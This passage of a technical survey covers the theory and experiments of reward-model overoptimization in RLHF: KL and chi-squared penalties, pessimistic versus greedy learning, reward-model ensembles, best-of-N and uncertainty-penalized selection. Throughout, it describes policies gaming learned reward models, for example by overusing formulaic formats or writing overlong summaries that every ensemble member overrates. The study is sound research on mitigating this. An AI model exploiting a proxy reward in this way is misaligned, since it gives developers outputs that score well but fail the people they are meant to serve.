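Even with the smaller factor, the greedy bound is worse than 10,000 once $\beta$ falls below about 0.3. But it can be the better bound when the penalty is strong, because it does not include the factor $D^2_{\pi^*}$. With $K$ separate responses to one prompt, that factor is $K-1$ even when the optimal policy equals the reference.

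The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example suggests that part of it is. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference gives a bad response with probability $e^{-10}$ (about 1 in 22,000) and a good one otherwise. The good response is better by 0.5. In a log of 11,000 pairs, there is a 37% chance that exactly one pair contains both responses, and the rater then prefers the bad one 38% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood sets the bad response's estimated advantage to the limit of 1, and the greedy policy gives that response half the time. The penalized suboptimality is then 0.68, so the average over all logs is at least 0.09. A pessimistic learner would avoid this, because its penalty on the bad response is far larger than any possible reward.

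If the bad response has probability $e^{-\eta}$, the same argument shows that a greedy learner can need on the order of $e^\eta$ comparisons before its loss becomes small, which is hundreds of millions for $\beta=0.05$. But this is a minimum size for the log and need not multiply $1/\varepsilon$. With a fixed set of responses, once the log is large enough to determine every reward to within about $\beta$, the intermediate policy is close to $\pi^*$ and the exponential factor disappears.

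The paper's experiments use online learning with six responses and values of $\eta$ from 1 to 3, so they don't test the difficult case. At $\eta=1$, greedy learning did about as well as optimistic learning, with slightly higher regret. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, found a similar pattern in theory for online learning, including learning from comparisons. Greedy learning has a better guarantee than deliberate exploration when the penalty is strong and a worse one when it is weak.

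### Weak penalties and forward KL

Papers from 2026 worked out what happens as the penalty weakens, though for logs of numerical rewards. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied $S$ contexts with $A$ responses each. If the optimal policy's density ratio is at most $C$, their pessimistic learner has a penalized suboptimality of about

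$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta\,SAC}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\right\},$$

and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. This improves on the 2025 upper bound by a factor of $SA$, because the penalty depends only on how often each response appears and not on the whole reward class.

The rate changes when $\eta^2=n/(SAC)$. With one context, ten responses, $C=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, this happens at 5,000 records, where the fast and slow rates both give 0.1. With 500,000 records, the fast rate gives 0.001 and the slow one 0.01. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) states the result for one context as a sample size of $AC/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$. The KL penalty therefore reduces the data needed only if the target error $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the penalty's weight $\beta$.

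The factor $A$ in the slow rate is surprising, because the corresponding bound for reward alone contains only $SC$. Ji and colleagues trace it to ties. Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among 30 responses, ten of which are equally good and better than the rest. A policy that always gives the same one of the ten has a density ratio of 30. Even a very weak KL penalty makes the optimal policy spread its probability over all ten, which lowers its density ratio to 3. With $A = 30$, $AC$ is therefore 90 for the penalized goal, while $C$ is 30 for reward alone. The extra factor mostly reflects this difference in $C$.

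Some developers use the *forward* KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which grows when a policy drops responses that the reference gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, proved the first $1/\varepsilon$ bounds for this goal, again with pessimism. For separate responses, their upper bound is of order $\eta\,C^2SA/\varepsilon$ and their lower bound is of order $\eta\,SA/\varepsilon$, so the right dependence on coverage is still unknown. The slow rate again returns when the penalty is weak.

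Forward KL gives much less protection against overrated responses. The optimal policy has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda(x)-r(x,y)},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the learner wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a one-in-a-million response and 0 to everything else. Since $\lambda$ is above 1, all the other responses together get less than 10% of the probability, and the overrated response gets over 90%. Under the usual KL penalty it would get about 2%.

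Greedy and pessimistic learning differ in tasks with several steps just as they do for single responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) obtains a $1/\varepsilon$ rate without pessimism, but with a factor exponential in $\eta$ and the number of steps. Adding pessimism makes that factor polynomial.

### What the fast rates imply for reward alone

A bound on the penalized goal also limits the loss in plain reward. For any comparator $\pi^{\dagger}$, adding the KL penalties back gives

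$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \Delta_\beta(\hat\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To bring the right-hand side down to $\varepsilon$, the developer must make $\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\eta$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$. The pessimistic bound of $\eta D^2_{\pi^*}/\varepsilon$ then becomes $D^2_{\pi^*}/\varepsilon^2$, the ordinary rate, while the greedy bound becomes exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if the comparator always gives a response that the reference gives half the time, reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes $\beta\approx0.007$. The pessimistic bound is then about 28,000 comparisons before accounting for coverage, class size and constants, while the $e^\eta$ factor in the greedy bound alone exceeds $10^{60}$.

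For the chi-squared penalty, the last term becomes $\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The penalized loss is of order $\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$, so the best choice of $\beta$ gives a total loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\chi^2}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\log\mathcal N}{n}} .$$

This is essentially the rate of χPO. Coverage did not matter for the penalized goal, but it comes back through the comparator's own penalty.

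The papers therefore disagree about pessimism less than their titles suggest. With a fixed, fairly strong KL penalty, pessimistic and greedy learning both achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, and greedy learning is simpler and can have the better bound. With a weak penalty, or when only reward matters, the greedy guarantee is useless unless the log covers all relevant responses.

Language models seem to fall on the side where the KL penalty is weak. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $\eta R$. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained for summarization could therefore be optimal for this goal only if $\eta R$ is at least 45, which makes the greedy factor $e^{\eta R}$ more than $10^{19}$. But these policies' density ratios are also extremely large, so a pessimistic learner would need a reward class that generalizes well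 enough from logged responses to keep $D^2_{\pi^*}$ moderate, and a pessimism penalty that measures the remaining uncertainty correctly.

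## Tests of pessimism with learned reward models (2022 to 2026)

Nobody can compute an exact confidence set for a reward model with billions of parameters. The tests of χPO, DPO with a supervised term, and APPO avoided the need for one by changing how the policy learns from the log. In other experiments, researchers kept an ordinary reward model, estimated where it was likely to be wrong, and lowered its scores there.

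### Measuring overoptimization

To measure overoptimization, researchers need the true reward of the responses a policy produces, and collecting enough human labels for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

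As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. Under the first formula, the score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back where it started at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose this formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $N=60{,}000$. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

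Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty left the gold score at any given KL divergence about the same, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the theoretical case against relying on a KL penalty alone.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons $M$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one for responses with independent, normally distributed rewards. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of the base policy can gain at most

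$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score of a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$). The fit was much worse for $\sqrt M$ (0.803) but almost as good for $\log M$ (0.990). These peaks are the best results over all values of $N$ tested, chosen using the gold score. A developer has no gold score and so can't tell when to stop.

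### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores $r_1,\dots,r_5$ of each response in three ways:

- the mean score;
- the worst-case score, which is the lowest of the five;
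- the variance-penalized score, which is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the five scores.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In some runs, the team also flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and $N=12{,}500$, ensembles improved the gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% with noisy labels. The worst-case and variance-penalized scores showed no overoptimization in best-of-$N$ sampling, but the mean score did when labels were noisy. Part of the gain comes from measuring at a very large $N$, where single proxies are past their peak. A developer who happened to choose the best $N$ for a single proxy would benefit less from an ensemble.

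With PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. The uncertainty penalty therefore let the policy move further from its starting point without lowering the gold score.

Disagreement between seeds is only a rough substitute for a confidence set. The five proxies differed only in the order of their training data and the initial values of their output layer. If the log contains a single misleading win for "Jacob Zuma", all five learn from it, and they may all overrate that answer. Training each model on a random resample of the log, drawn with replacement, would help somewhat. Each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting a given comparison, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one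 of the five models would be trained without the misleading win. But Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full log because using less data produced worse reward models.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

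The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, because the policy moved toward responses that its own reward model overrated. Ensembles did better than single models. Those with different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, because models with the same pretraining seed shared more of these errors.

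Comparison data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant can differ between the models in an ensemble. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, its score is always the minimum, so the other models have no effect under the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. Even with this fix, taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

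None of these ensembles eliminated overoptimization. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these habits high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Under the theory, a confidence set should include reward functions that give no credit for format if the log can't rule them out, but training several similar networks on the same log may never produce such a function.

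Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small trainable adapters, as well as methods that average the models' parameters. Averaging leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement to measure. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) replaces the ensemble with an uncertainty estimate for one trained reward model. Ensembles that need less computation still miss errors that come from the log, as full ensembles do.

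### One formula for the three scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three of Coste and colleagues' scores from one expression. Let $p$ be a distribution over plausible rewards for a response, such as equal weight on each model's score. An adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them:

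$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary's best choice is proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which puts more weight on low scores. $\tilde r$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ goes to zero. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance-penalized score with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

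Suppose three reward models give "Jacob Zuma" scores of 4, 4 and 1, and all three give the long answer 2.5. The scores for "Jacob Zuma" have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance-penalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −7.00 |

The long answer scores 2.5 for every $\beta$, so the exact formula prefers it when $\beta$ is below about 2.2. The variance-penalized score is a good approximation for large $\beta$, but when $\beta$ is below 0.5 it is lower than all three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance-penalized score for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five models, though, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

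They also propose using the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which would leave no separate weight to tune. But they acknowledge that the two have different roles, and the derivation doesn't require them to be equal. The penalty isn't a confidence bound, because its size in standard deviations, $\sigma/(2\beta)$, varies with $\sigma$. At $\beta=0.1$, a response with $\sigma=0.5$ loses 2.5 standard deviations, while one with $\sigma=0.1$ loses only half of one. If all three models gave "Jacob Zuma" a 4, the formula would return 4 for every $\beta$. The paper contains no experiments.

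### Choosing among N sampled answers

Best-of-$N$ sampling needs no policy training, so it is a simple way to study overoptimization. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, with a reward of 0.9, and nearly all the others have a reward of 0.5. The reward model scores these correctly. But one answer in 1,000 is worthless, and the reward model gives it a perfect 1. The expected true reward is then:

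| Answers sampled | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.81 |
| 37 | 3.6% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | below 0.001 |

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-$N$ returns the bad answer if it has the highest score.

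Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a theorem. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the base policy, which is 0.001 in the example. Best-of-$N$ can raise an answer's probability at most $N$-fold, so its mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, its loss relative to a comparator policy is at most of order

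$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms, where $C$ is the comparator's average density ratio, the coefficient that appears in the guarantee for χPO. The first term shrinks with $N$ and the second grows. The best choice of $N$ gives a loss of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. The paper proves that best-of-$N$ can't improve on the rate $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in general, although the lower bound for an arbitrary method is only $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants, these rates are 0.10 and 0.032.

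Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$. With the constant absorbed into $\lambda$, its density ratios are

$$w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

The algorithm draws $N$ answers and finds the $\lambda$ for which the average of $w$ is 1. It then goes through the answers one by one and accepts each with probability $w(y)/w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the weight for the highest possible reward. It returns the first one it accepts.

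In the example with $\beta=0.04$ and a large sample, $\lambda$ is about 0.505. The algorithm always accepts the worthless answer if it comes up, accepts a good answer 80% of the time and never accepts an ordinary one. Good answers are 100 times as common as the worthless one, so the algorithm returns the worthless answer 1.2% of the time. The expected true reward is 0.89, higher than best-of-$N$ achieves for any $N$. A larger $N$ does no harm because the algorithm stops at the first answer it accepts, after about 12 draws on average, instead of searching for the highest score.

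Theorem 4.1 states that once $N$ exceeds about $1/\beta$, up to logarithms, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The three terms have the same form as those in the guarantee for χPO. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, they match the lower bound up to a constant, no matter how large $N$ is. But again, the developer usually doesn't know the best $\beta$. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way would take about $e^{1/\beta}$ draws, or 72 billion for $\beta=0.04$.

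The experiments compared the two rules at $N=8{,}192$ on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU exam. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated the answers. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, with the pessimistic rule first and best-of-$N$ second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
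|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule scored higher in eight of the 12 cases, but many of the differences are not statistically significant. The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tests. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, which was run with the best $\beta$ for each case, while best-of-$N$ was run with a fixed, very large $N$. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-$N$ did worse than not selecting at all.

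Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because each answer is either right or wrong. A policy that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, raises the probability of each by the same factor, so its largest and average density ratios are equal, and best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is already close to optimal. This implies that graded rewards, such as scores for the quality of a proof, would test the method better.

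### Estimating uncertainty from the reward model's own features

The chi-squared rule limits every rare answer in the same way, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticize this as too conservative and estimate the uncertainty of each answer instead. They adapt methods that reward a learner for exploring situations it can't yet predict, turning the reward into a penalty.

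They take the features $T(x,y)$ that a frozen reward model computes in one of its middle layers, and train a small second network $P$ to predict them from typical answers. The prediction error should be small for familiar answers and large for unusual ones. The new score is

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2 .$$

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and the OASST reward model scored them. The team trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), also test whether it generalizes. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best $N$ and then at $N=512$.

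| Score used to select | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak by 3.3 points, so it did more than stop the search early. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network, as some exploration methods do, worked much worse. With a relative penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy at $N=512$ was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with random ones.

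On the two harder benchmarks, the best policy did not use the reward model's score at all. This is hard to explain if the method is interpreted as a lower confidence bound, because an uncertainty penalty alone should not indicate which answers are correct. Case studies in the paper suggest that the predictor learned what typical GSM8K answers look like, including the required format for the final answer, while the reward model gave higher scores to long explanations that often lacked this format. The penalty therefore works partly as a check on format. A more accurate predictor gave slightly worse results, probably because it learned to predict the features of unusual answers too.

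Yu and colleagues also prove that the method helps in a simplified setting where answers have normally distributed features and the reward model errs only in directions that don't affect the true reward. Best-of-$N$ then loses a fixed fraction of the best available reward, about 29% if the error varies as much as the true reward does. The pessimistic rule's loss stays bounded as $N$ grows, so it becomes negligible relative to the best reward. But the true reward of best-of-$N$ still rises with $N$ in this setting, so the theorem explains why best-of-$N$ falls short of the optimum but not the drop from 17.3% to 1.7%. Gao and colleagues had similarly noted in 2022 that independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold score fall.

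### Conservative training followed by online training

These tests apply pessimism when the policy optimizes a reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy that was conservative in offline training stays safer when online training follows, and concluded that it becomes more vulnerable.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by DPO on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ set to 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the estimated reward. The true reward was the share of correct final answers. To measure damage, they divided each reward by its initial value and summed, over training, the amount by which the estimated reward exceeded the true one. The total was 31.1 for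 $\beta = 0.310$, 43.0 for $\beta = 1.000$ and 145.8 for $\beta = 2.379$.

The proposed mechanism is that a large $\beta$ concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses, where the reward models disagree more and online training can exploit their errors. Average disagreement did rise with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. If the result holds up, it matters in practice because developers often follow offline training with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and they might choose a large $\beta$ believing it is the safe option.

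The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three values of $\beta$. The most conservative policy became slightly more varied during online training, but its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two. According to the paper's proposition, entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in its appendix leads to the opposite result.

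A more basic problem with the damage measure is that it divides by the initial reward, which comparisons determine only up to an additive constant, so the result is arbitrary. An estimated reward that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has grown sixfold, but if 1 is added to every reward, the same rise is only 45%. The gap was also negative for most of the training, which means that the true reward had grown more than the estimated one, the opposite of the paper's interpretation. For the smallest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million. This would happen if the first evaluation found no correct answers and a later one found about 36%, because the formula then divides by a safety constant of roughly $10^{-7}$. If so, almost any correct answer would have reduced the measured damage for that run to zero.

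The experiment also tests only three values of $\beta$, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level can't be right. The weight of the KL penalty during online training rose with $\beta$, so the experiment can't separate the effects of offline conservatism and the online penalty. A convincing test would hold the online penalty fixed, repeat each run and report plain accuracy.

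Even a clean replication would not contradict the offline theorems, which bound the suboptimality of the policy produced by offline training and do not cover further optimization of that policy against a different reward. The online stage in this experiment was greedy, since it maximized the average score of the three models without penalizing their disagreement. A large $\beta$ in DPO also only strengthens the KL penalty, which is not pessimism in the sense of the theorems.
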